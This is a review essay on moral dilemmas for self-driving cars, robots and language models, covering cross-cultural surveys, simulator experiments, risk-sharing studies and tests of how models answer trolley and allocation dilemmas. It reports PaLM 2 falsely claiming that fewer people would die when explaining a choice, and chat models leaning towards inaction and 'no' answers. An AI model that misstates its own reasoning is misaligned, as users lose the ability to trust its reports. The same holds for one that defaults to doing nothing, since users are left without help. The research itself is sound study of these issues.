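The Moral Machine was available only in English when it opened. Between November 2016 and March 2017, the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. According to Awad and colleagues, two bilingual native speakers of each language translated the text and checked it by translating it back. The team did not add Hindi, Indonesian or Swahili, so players in India, Indonesia and Kenya often had to use a second language. People who could do so may differ in other ways from those in the same country who could not.

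To test the effect of wording, Awad and colleagues repeated the clustering using only players who had relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, and found the same three clusters. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the broad pattern, although a picture of an executive or a homeless person may not mean the same thing everywhere.

Wording is a bigger concern in studies of abstract principles. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), people judged moral dilemmas in several languages. Arabic and Hindi speakers gave high priority to rights, Spanish speakers emphasised collective welfare, and Russian speakers leaned towards duty. These could be real cultural differences, or the words for "right" and "duty" could have different associations in each language. The study was not about machines, and its participants were not national samples.

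Internet access is harder to rule out as an explanation. If only prosperous, educated people in a poor country played the game, they might resemble players in rich countries more than they resembled their neighbours, and national differences would look smaller than they are. False differences could also appear if the website attracted different kinds of people in different countries. Players' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion had little effect on their choices, so a different mix of these traits probably can't explain the clusters. Other traits, such as an interest in technology, might still matter.

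The 2020 trolley data are also unrepresentative. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had a college education. No African country reached the minimum of 200 participants, and India was the only South Asian country that did. Awad and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried to collect moral preferences from nationally representative samples in so many countries. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of utilitarian answers to trolley problems in a community of small-scale cultivators in Nicaragua, which suggests that such answers are not limited to educated internet users.

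The number of players per country in the Moral Machine ranged from 101 to 448,125, yet the clustering and the correlations count every country equally. Suppose each player judged two accidents that tested age, and a country's AMCE for age came out at 0.49. With 101 players, the margin of error would be about ±0.12, so the true figure could easily be 0.40 or 0.60. With 448,125 players, it would be about ±0.002. Random error could therefore easily put a small country in the wrong cluster. It can't explain why the clusters overall match a map of cultures, though, because it would tend to blur them.

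A comparison of just two samples can mislead, because the samples often differ in more than culture. The Czech version of Sundvall and colleagues' boating experiment, for example, also changed the setting and recruitment method, so culture may not explain why its results for the android differed.

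## Driving simulators, uncertain risks and ordinary traffic

Most of the dilemmas in these studies specify who will die. A real car has only estimates from imperfect sensors, so critics doubt that people's answers to such dilemmas can guide its design. Researchers have tested this objection by putting people in driving simulators and by writing dilemmas in which deaths are possible but not certain.

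### Whether real cars face such dilemmas

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids point out three differences between this case and the trolley problem it resembles. Groups of people decide how to program a car long before any crash, whereas the person at the trolley switch decides on the spot. Carmakers can't set aside moral and legal responsibility the way trolley stories do. And a car has to work with probabilities instead of stipulated deaths, since the truck driver might regain control, for instance, or the pedestrian might jump clear.

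Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that cars will often face such a choice. A trolley case requires a crash that nobody can avoid and an agent that can still control who gets hurt. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't steer. If they work and the car is moving slowly when a pedestrian steps out, swerving into a wall may only injure the passenger. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car may have no time to choose. Himmelreich presents this as a worry rather than a proof because it depends on engineering. He rejects the simpler objection that dilemmas are rare, because rare events happen eventually and the car needs some programmed response to them.

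His argument is strongest when the choice is between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's. It is weaker when the car must hit one of two pedestrians, because a car moving slowly enough to steer can still kill a pedestrian.

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2020), Davnall argues that a car's best response to any such case is an emergency stop. Even if that is right, an emergency stop covers only the last second or two. By then the car has already set its speed and lane position, which put some people at more risk than others. According to *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024), a Google patent describes a car that moves away from a truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other. Although no car ever has to choose whom to hit, a policy like that changes who gets hurt over millions of trips.

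Driving policies distribute risk whether or not dilemmas occur, but it doesn't follow that people's answers to dilemmas where death is certain tell us how they want cars to distribute that risk. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reasonably asks critics to identify a difference that stops judgments about trolleys from applying to cars. Critics most often name uncertainty, and experiments can test whether it matters.

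### Choices at the wheel

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 people sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane. Participants couldn't brake, but they could use the arrow keys to choose which obstacle to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to decide in the slow version and one second in the fast version.

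The researchers then tried to predict the 909 choices in each version with a value-of-life model, which gives every kind of obstacle a single number. Leaving aside any preference for a particular lane, the chance that a driver spares obstacle A instead of obstacle B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*v*_A − *v*_B)).

In the slow version, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model gives the boy a 65.5 percent chance of being spared over the man. The researchers compared this model with a more detailed one that had a separate estimate for every pair of obstacles, and a cruder one that had a single value for each of five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, humans and groups).

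| Model | Parameters | Correct predictions, four seconds | Correct predictions, one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for each pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| A value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| A value for each category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The category model did almost as well as the obstacle model, even though it treated a child and an adult as equals. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from easy choices, such as hitting an object instead of a person, which reveal little about whether a simple scale captures what drivers think lives are worth. There was very little data on the harder choices, since each pair of obstacles appeared only about six times per version. A man and a woman were paired in five of the slow trials, and participants hit the man in four of them, although the model predicted that they would hit the woman slightly more often. Sütfeld and colleagues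 also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time, which made the remaining choices a little easier to predict.

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, cite this study as evidence that drivers favour younger people. The evidence is weak because, although children got higher values than adults, distinguishing between the two didn't improve the predictions. They add that related simulator studies found a similar preference for saving more lives, though pavements and pedestrian crossings affected whom participants were willing to hit.

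Two studies in *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written versions of traffic dilemmas and found only minor differences in whom people spared, although participants found it easier to put themselves in the virtual situation (5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 for text). Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues that found a much larger difference for the footbridge dilemma. About 10 percent of people endorsed pushing the stranger when they read about it, while up to 70 percent pushed him in virtual reality. A questionnaire may therefore be a good guide to which lane people would choose, but not to whether they would push someone.

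### Why a driver's reaction is weak evidence

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that a car's ethical decisions should match those that humans make in the same context, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8 percent of trials if they had four seconds to decide, and in 12 percent if they had one second, which is still more time than many real drivers get. Nobody would want a car to copy those mistakes, and Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that algorithms may be much better than people at deciding under severe time pressure.

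Even without mistakes, drivers' choices may not show what they want a car to do. In the slow version, participants were somewhat reluctant to change lanes when the two obstacles had similar values. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that participants may have been trying to reduce their own guilt. A car feels no guilt, so a driver who stays in lane for that reason may still want a car to do something else.

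A simulator records what people do when they are responsible, not what they think a machine should do. Malle draws the same distinction between a decision and a moral judgment. In Kallioinen and colleagues' animations, people accepted a swerve for the sake of fewer pedestrians when the car drove itself, which suggests that the two can differ. The simulator also left out drivers' most obvious concern, their own safety, because neither lane put them in danger.

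This matters in practice because some self-driving systems learn by imitating recorded human driving. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) proposes training such systems to behave like virtuous drivers ("phronesis" is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom). The systems would then avoid copying drivers' panic, but someone must still decide which drivers count as virtuous.

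### Chances in place of certain deaths

Krügel (2024), in a doctoral thesis also called *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, summarizes three studies that tested how uncertainty affects answers to the trolley problem, with 1,011 Americans. In the standard switch case, 92 percent wanted to divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1 percent chance of escaping, 91 percent still did, which suggests that uncertainty in itself does not fundamentally change moral judgments. Support then fell gradually as their chances improved, to 49 percent when they had an 80 percent chance of escaping.

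An even split makes sense at that point, because if five people each face a 20 percent risk of death, one will die on average, the same number as on the side track. But people who cared only about the average number of deaths would have diverted the trolley whenever the risk was higher, and some participants did not. They may have given extra weight to the chance that nobody would die.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1 percent, while the chance of hitting the five ranged from 1 percent down to 0.2 percent. The answers were nearly identical to those about the trolley, although every risk was about a hundred times smaller. When the risks were equal, 90 percent wanted the car to endanger the single worker. These results are evidence against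 the claim that we can learn nothing about risk from judgments about certain deaths. They don't show what people want when the car can't estimate the chances.

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) also covered that case. In the first experiment, 872 people read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane, with a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian, or brake while swerving towards a bystander on the pavement. For some participants the chance of hitting the bystander was 50 percent, and for others the car couldn't estimate it.

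People mostly wanted the car to stay in its lane. *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, puts the share at more than 85 percent overall and about 70 percent when the bystander's risk was unknown. The overall figure probably averages over large differences, because Meder and colleagues report that preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities. Nobody wanted the car to swerve when staying carried a 20 percent risk and swerving a 50 percent risk, and people found staying more acceptable even when both risks were 50 percent. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see braking in lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimize the expected harm.

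In the second experiment, 766 people gave their judgments after the event. If the car had stayed in its lane, their views about what it should do didn't depend on whether it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40 percent preferred swerving when it had hit no one, but less than 20 percent did when it had hit someone. A company whose car swerves for good reasons may therefore get little credit for them if the car hits someone.

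People may have favoured staying in lane because it was the default, or because they were following something like the innocence norm. The pedestrian was in the road and the bystander was on the pavement, so staying in lane also protected someone who had kept out of traffic. An experiment could separate the two motives by putting both people in the road. A general dislike of intervening seems less likely to explain the result, because about half of Krügel's participants still diverted the trolley when either option would kill one person on average.

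Both sets of studies asked about chances of death, but many crashes only injure people. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which people were asked to program their own car to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how much risk of injury they perceived, a factor missing from surveys in which every crash is fatal.

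### Where to drive in the lane

According to Krügel's thesis, engineers usually respond to trolley problems by trying to avoid every collision. But a car that only minimizes collisions treats a crash with a full minibus like a crash with a lone driver. Suppose a self-driving car with nobody inside travels between two other cars, with five people in the left one and one in the right. Any collision kills everyone involved. Moving right halves the risk of hitting the left car but doubles the risk of hitting the right one:

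| Per million trips | Car in the middle | Car further right |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the car carrying five | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collisions with the car carrying one | 1 | 2 |
| All collisions | 2 | 2.5 |
| Deaths | 6 | 4.5 |

Moving right causes more crashes but fewer deaths. It also shifts danger onto the lone driver, who has done nothing to deserve it.

Krügel and Uhl put this kind of choice to a representative sample of 1,807 Germans. Each saw one traffic scene and used a 99-position slider to move a self-driving car between two other road users. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and red bars showed how the risk on each side changed. Participants knew that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved.

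With one person in each car, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one car carried more people, they gave that car more room, but the adjustment was modest. Going from one person on each side to five against one moved the self-driving car by about nine positions. Participants evidently wanted to take numbers into account without making the lone driver bear a much larger risk.

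Some participants imagined riding in the self-driving car, so moving it away from the middle raised their own risk. They still moved it about six or seven positions. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92 percent knew that the middle was safest for the passenger, so a misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. Krügel and Uhl found no reliable difference between passengers and observers, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

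Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, which would make the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described less severe. That may be true, but Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers, whereas Krügel and Uhl asked only where the car should drive. Their participants might still choose a car that stays in the middle if they had to pay for it.

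In other scenes a cyclist replaced the car on the right. Participants gave the cyclist slightly more room than a lone driver, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). The main reason to give cyclists extra room on a real road is that they get hurt more easily, but this did not apply in the scenes because every collision killed everyone involved.

### Passing a cyclist and bending a rule

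Himmelreich thinks the hard questions about self-driving cars arise in everyday situations, such as at crosswalks, and that a whole city has to settle them together. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) examines one such situation. A self-driving car taking a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist going half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the empty opposite lane, and there is no legal place to pass in sight.

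The car can wait, squeeze past within its lane or cross the lines. Squeezing past obeys the road markings but leaves the cyclist little room. The car can leave plenty of room by crossing the lines, but that breaks the law. Waiting is legal and safe, but if the car would otherwise travel at 40 kilometres an hour, each kilometre behind the cyclist delays the passenger by a minute and a half. Drivers behind the car may also lose patience and try something more dangerous.

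Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. When asked general questions about planning a manoeuvre, the experts gave 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, law, fairness, comfort and local custom. Some of the reasons conflicted. One expert thought a car should stop at a red light even when there is no hazard, out of respect for shared norms, while another warned that a car allowed to take no risk might never move. In the cyclist case, the experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues propose letting a car depart from a traffic rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine more important values.

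The interviews help identify the relevant considerations, but they can't show what the public wants. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and people who work on these vehicles may be more comfortable with flexible rules than cyclists who share the road with them.

Cecchini and colleagues studied attitudes to minor violations, though with human drivers. They asked 457 professional ethicists to rate everyday traffic stories from 1 to 10. In one, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The ethicists who read the stories rated breaking the rule higher than following it (5.17 against 3.79), while those who watched them as video clips rated it lower (3.28 against 4.94). Readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver. A designer could conclude from the text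 results that people forgive small violations and from the video results that they don't.

The driver's character had a larger and steadier effect. Ethicists rated good drivers 2.39 points above bad ones, and the difference appeared in both formats. This finding is hard to apply to a driverless taxi. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's goals and driving style could serve as its character, but in these stories the driver's character was defined partly by the reason for the trip. A taxi that bent rules for good reasons would have to rely on passengers, who could lie, to report whether they were late for a meeting or taking an injured cat to the vet.

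### Driverless taxis on the road

Similar situations have already arisen with real driverless taxis. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo gained approval to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours without a safety driver. Krügel's thesis describes a Waymo taxi that drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to pass people on unicycles and scooters, which is close to the cyclist case. Another Waymo taxi stopped in the middle of a key intersection and caused a morning rush-hour traffic jam.

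The most serious incident came that October, when a Cruise taxi ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her several metres as it drove to the side of the road. Cruise lost its licence for a time. The dragging raised the question of what a car should do after a collision, which dilemmas about whom to hit leave out. Krügel and two colleagues had already put that question to 1,138 Americans. Participants chose between two courses of action, either of which could cause a fatal accident. In some versions, the car would stop, call the police and record the accident only if it took one of the two courses. This changed people's preferences, although these steps could not save anyone. Most participants also assumed, often wrongly, that self-driving cars could already do these things.

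None of these accounts describes a car choosing between victims, but a few incidents can't show how often such choices arise. Crash reports are also a poor source, because they describe what the car hit but not whether it could have taken another course that would have endangered someone else. To find that out, investigators would need the software's record of the courses it rejected. Shifts in risk are even harder to see in a single crash and would show up only across many, for instance if a fleet injured fewer passengers but more cyclists per million kilometres than human drivers do on the same streets.

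## How language models answer the same dilemmas

Some engineers hope to use language models, AI systems trained on text, to help self-driving cars make decisions, and many people ask them for moral advice. Researchers have therefore given the models dilemmas from human surveys and compared the answers. Larger models' answers mostly favor saving more lives, as people's do, but their answers about age and sex can change when the options are labeled differently.

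### Turning a survey into a prompt

The simplest method is to ask models the exact question that people were asked. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026) did this with ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, and repeated the question when a model refused to choose.

The Moral Machine shows its accidents as pictures, so Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, described the two outcomes of each accident in text as "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better for autonomous driving. He gave 50,000 generated accidents to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and 10,000 to GPT-4, all in their 2023 versions. For each model, he calculated the game's nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) and combined their differences from the human values into a single distance, *D*, much as Awad and colleagues did to compare countries.

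The two GPT models chose most like people. GPT-4 favoured larger groups, legal crossers, and humans over pets, as people did, but more strongly. PaLM 2 chose least like people and slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto asked it why it had saved the smaller group, it often answered falsely that fewer people would die, so a model's stated reason is poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

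### Answers that depend on labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in Takemoto's accident scenarios. In those that compared groups of different sizes, "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times in four. A program that always answered "Case 1" would get an AMCE of about 0.50 for saving more lives, almost the same as the human score of 0.51. Its answers would also appear to show a preference for pets over humans, by a similar margin.

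Oh and Demberg balanced the accidents and repeated the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed several preferences, but many differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. They then gave four other models 16 versions of each prompt, with changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B (2024), gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of accidents. The three smaller models did so in 1.3 percent or less.

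Some of Llama 3.1 70B's preferences were steadier than others. For each change of wording, Oh and Demberg checked whether the original prompt and two altered versions all produced the same answer. Random answers would fail this check 75 percent of the time. The model failed it in 16 percent of dilemmas between saving humans and saving pets, 22 percent of those between larger and smaller groups, 59 percent of those about age and 70 percent of those about sex. It seems to have had a real preference for saving larger groups but hardly any settled preference between men and women. Yet printing the label "Case 2" before "Case 1" raised the failure rate for group size to 73 percent.

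The wording of the instruction may also affect a model's answers. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred to save fewer characters, the opposite of Takemoto's result. The paper suggests that the phrase in Takemoto's instruction about what is better for autonomous driving influenced the model, but does not test this. The unbalanced accident scenarios in his study could also have contributed to the difference.

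### Larger models and human averages

bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models and found that larger models tended to be closer to people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* then covered 75 model configurations, 95 percent of them from 2024 and 2025. Distance from the human results fell with model size *S* roughly as

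*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

The distance between a model's answers and people's answers shrank by about 21 percent with each tenfold increase in model size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. Once the analysis accounted for size and reasoning, newer models were no closer than older ones.

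Model size explained only about half of the variation, and part of the trend may come from the test itself. *Scaling Laws* refers readers to Takemoto's original study for how it generated the accident scenarios. If those scenarios were still unbalanced, smaller models could look less human partly because they more often choose an answer by its label.

Closeness to the game's averages is also a questionable goal, because when surveys let people choose equal treatment, most want cars to ignore sex, fitness and social status. A model that ignored all three but otherwise matched the human players would have a distance of √(0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²), or about 0.40, so it would score worse than a model that favoured executives over homeless people as much as the players did.

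The models may also have learned the game's results from their training data, which most companies don't disclose. Many articles report that players spared the young, and a model trained on those articles could reproduce that preference without having seen any particular accident. *Scaling Laws* argues that memorization can't explain the trend, because the game can generate too many different accidents for a model to have seen each one, but that argument doesn't rule out learning the preference from articles.

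### The same accidents in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on six of the preferences the game measures. The researchers translated 460 accident scenarios into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented the options in both orders. Their misalignment score ranges from 0, for a perfect match with people, to 2.45.

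Only three models scored below 0.6, and even a score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on each preference. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to human preferences and GPT-4o Mini was furthest away, partly because its answers were absolute. For example, it spared humans over pets every time, which raised its misalignment score because human players sometimes spared the pets.

Language made a clear difference, but most models did no better in widely spoken languages than in others. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It also gave more weight to animals in a group of languages that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. Speakers of these languages don't share an obvious culture, so the pattern may have more to do with translation or how well the model handles each language than with local values.

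Jin and colleagues also tested two Llama 3 models with five rewordings of each prompt in 14 languages. The models gave the same answer to at least four of the five rewordings in 75.9 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent for random answers. This result is more reassuring than Oh and Demberg's, but Oh and Demberg required agreement across 16 prompts and also changed the labels.

### Kidneys, coin tosses and fair shares

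Allocation questions test whether a model weighs several considerations as people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models, like most people, generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

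The models often disagreed with people when these considerations conflicted. People usually chose a 30-year-old who drank heavily over a 70-year-old who rarely drank, if their health was otherwise the same. Many models usually chose the 70-year-old. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the person who rarely drank, while DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient. The preference for light drinkers resembles the innocence norm, but a model could also be treating heavy drinking as a medical risk.

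The models were also much more uniform than people. Across 14 choices, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 percent of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people used it regularly and the models rarely did. A system that always gives the same answer would hide how divided people are and almost never choose the lottery that some philosophers defend, though a hospital might welcome its consistency.

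Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 77 percent of new decisions, up from 58 percent before fine-tuning and about as many as a simple decision tree. The models also learned to toss coins, but over 60 percent of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

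Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, studied how models divide goods and money. In one of their examples, two people value three goods differently, and each rule recommends a different division:

| Rule | First person's value | Second person's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Maximin | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Equal benefit, with one good left over | 35 | 35 | 70 |

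When asked for the fairest division, people often chose to minimize inequality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely did so unless the division was also appealing in another way, such as leaving nobody envious of another's share. If the prompt didn't ask for fairness, the models favoured the greatest total benefit. This fits poorly with Kneer and Viehoff's finding that people are more likely to want fairness put ahead of total benefit when an AI decides than when a human does, although their study concerned scarce medical resources.

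The format also affected these answers. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked from a list of divisions instead of working one out, they consistently chose the most equal one, so their earlier answers may partly reflect difficulty finding an equal division.

### A bias towards "no" and doing nothing

In the usual trolley story, a model that refuses to divert the trolley may be following a rule against killing, or it may just favour inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found evidence that models favour inaction. They gave 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, according to *New research reveals hidden biases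 in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Human participants showed no such bias. Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

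*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 moral conflicts, each with two versions. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the question is whether you will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend will do it unless you stop them, and the question is whether you will. Someone with a settled view about the deer should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

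| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Within each model family, the larger model was less likely to answer "no" to both versions of a dilemma. Lee and colleagues call this pattern omission bias, but "no" means doing nothing in both versions, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from the habit of saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues also selected difficult conflicts, for which the average rate of two "no" answers was 30 percent, compared with about 17 percent in a random sample. Prompting models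 to consider moral principles before answering reduced the rate, but sometimes increased the rate of two "yes" answers.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, and the newest model in any of them is Qwen3.5. Lee and colleagues used general moral conflicts rather than rescue cases, so their results don't show how a newer model would direct the robot lifeguard.

### Training a model to follow a rule

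Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give GPT-4o a moral rule through fine-tuning. They made two versions of the August 2024 model, each trained on 400 examples of a game in which one player cooperates or defects and the other then responds. The examples for the first version maximized the player's own expected payoff. Those for the second maximized

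(1 − κ) × (own payoff, given how others are likely to act) + κ × (own payoff if the other player followed the same strategy),

with κ set at 0.5. The second term represents Kant's idea that you should act on principles you would want everyone to follow.

The researchers then asked each version the questions about self-driving cars from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, 200 times per study. The original GPT-4o and both new versions always said that a car should sacrifice its one passenger to save ten pedestrians, compared with about three-quarters of people. They differed more when asked how likely they were, from 0 to 100, to buy a car:

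| Type of car and fellow passenger | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 | 27 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 36.5 |
| Protects passengers, family member | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 46.4 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 21.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 41.3 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the new versions acquired stable and distinct preferences. Training on a simple game clearly changed answers about cars, but the change doesn't closely match the intended rules. With a family member on board, the self-interested version gave the life-saving car an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 40. On a 0-to-100 scale, that requires about one run in five to have answered 100 (certain to buy) and the rest 0 (certain not to). It also gave the protective car 0 every time,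 which is odd for a purely self-interested buyer. The moral version treated relatives and coworkers almost alike, but the original GPT-4o already came fairly close to that.

A language model doesn't buy a car or risk dying in one, so its answer about a purchase is closer to a prediction of what someone might say. Answers about crashes have a similar limitation, since a model that writes "swerve" is describing an action without taking it. To learn what a model would do, researchers would have to let it control a simulated vehicle and record its steering and braking, including in runs where it isn't told that it faces a moral dilemma.

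## Ways to build the norms into a machine

Engineers have built machines whose rule for choosing one group over another can be inspected, unlike a language model's, which nobody writes down. They either wrote the rule themselves or derived it from people's answers by a known procedure. Their designs show how much a norm leaves undecided until somebody has to program it, and what a machine must detect to follow it.

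### Simulating each action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, imagine a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The robot has a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what will happen to both of them after each action the robot could take. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a slow collision:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
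|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, into the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then chooses an action by a fixed rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it does what is safest for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case, it moves forward and to the right, and bumps into the person before they reach the hole.

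Winfield and colleagues programmed a small wheeled robot to keep a second robot from driving into a hole. The second robot stood in for a person and couldn't detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Every half second, the rescuer simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. In every run, it drove into the second robot's path and triggered that robot's collision avoidance, which turned it away from the hole.

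The researchers then put two robots in danger at once. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, says there was clearly time to save one. But the rescuer would start towards one robot, turn when its next simulation showed the other in danger, and reach neither. It succeeded mostly by luck, when small differences in starting time or position meant it detected one robot's danger first. The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because Winfield thinks ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule.

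It is wrong under every rule for rescue to lose both people when there is time to save one. Even Taurek thought a rescuer had to save somebody. A coin toss would have been enough here if the robot had stuck to the result, so a rescue machine also needs a rule for when to stop reconsidering.

The original rule also doesn't specify how to combine the danger to several people. In the boating accident, adding up the scores would send the robot to the motorboaters, while using only the worst score would give the same tie as maximin. The innocence norm is harder to include because the simulator predicts the next ten seconds, but fault depends on earlier events. The robot would need a separate record of who caused the accident.

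Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that a robot can estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build one around duties or virtues. The rule in these experiments shows the difficulty. It resembles the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, that a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, but it allows a collision whenever the alternative is worse, so it is not a firm rule against causing harm through action.

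According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Vanderelst and Winfield later added a consequence engine to a humanoid robot, where it interrupted plans that would break one of Asimov's laws. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how researchers verified the earlier system by turning its numerical scores into logical comparisons of how bad an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. This kind of verification can show that a machine will follow its rule, but not that the information it acts on is correct.

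In the 2014 experiments, an external tracking system supplied every robot's position, and the researchers told the rescuer where the hole was. A lifeguard robot would have to find swimmers in waves by itself. If it misjudged a swimmer's position, its simulation could predict that someone who was drowning would be safe.

### Scoring paths by risk

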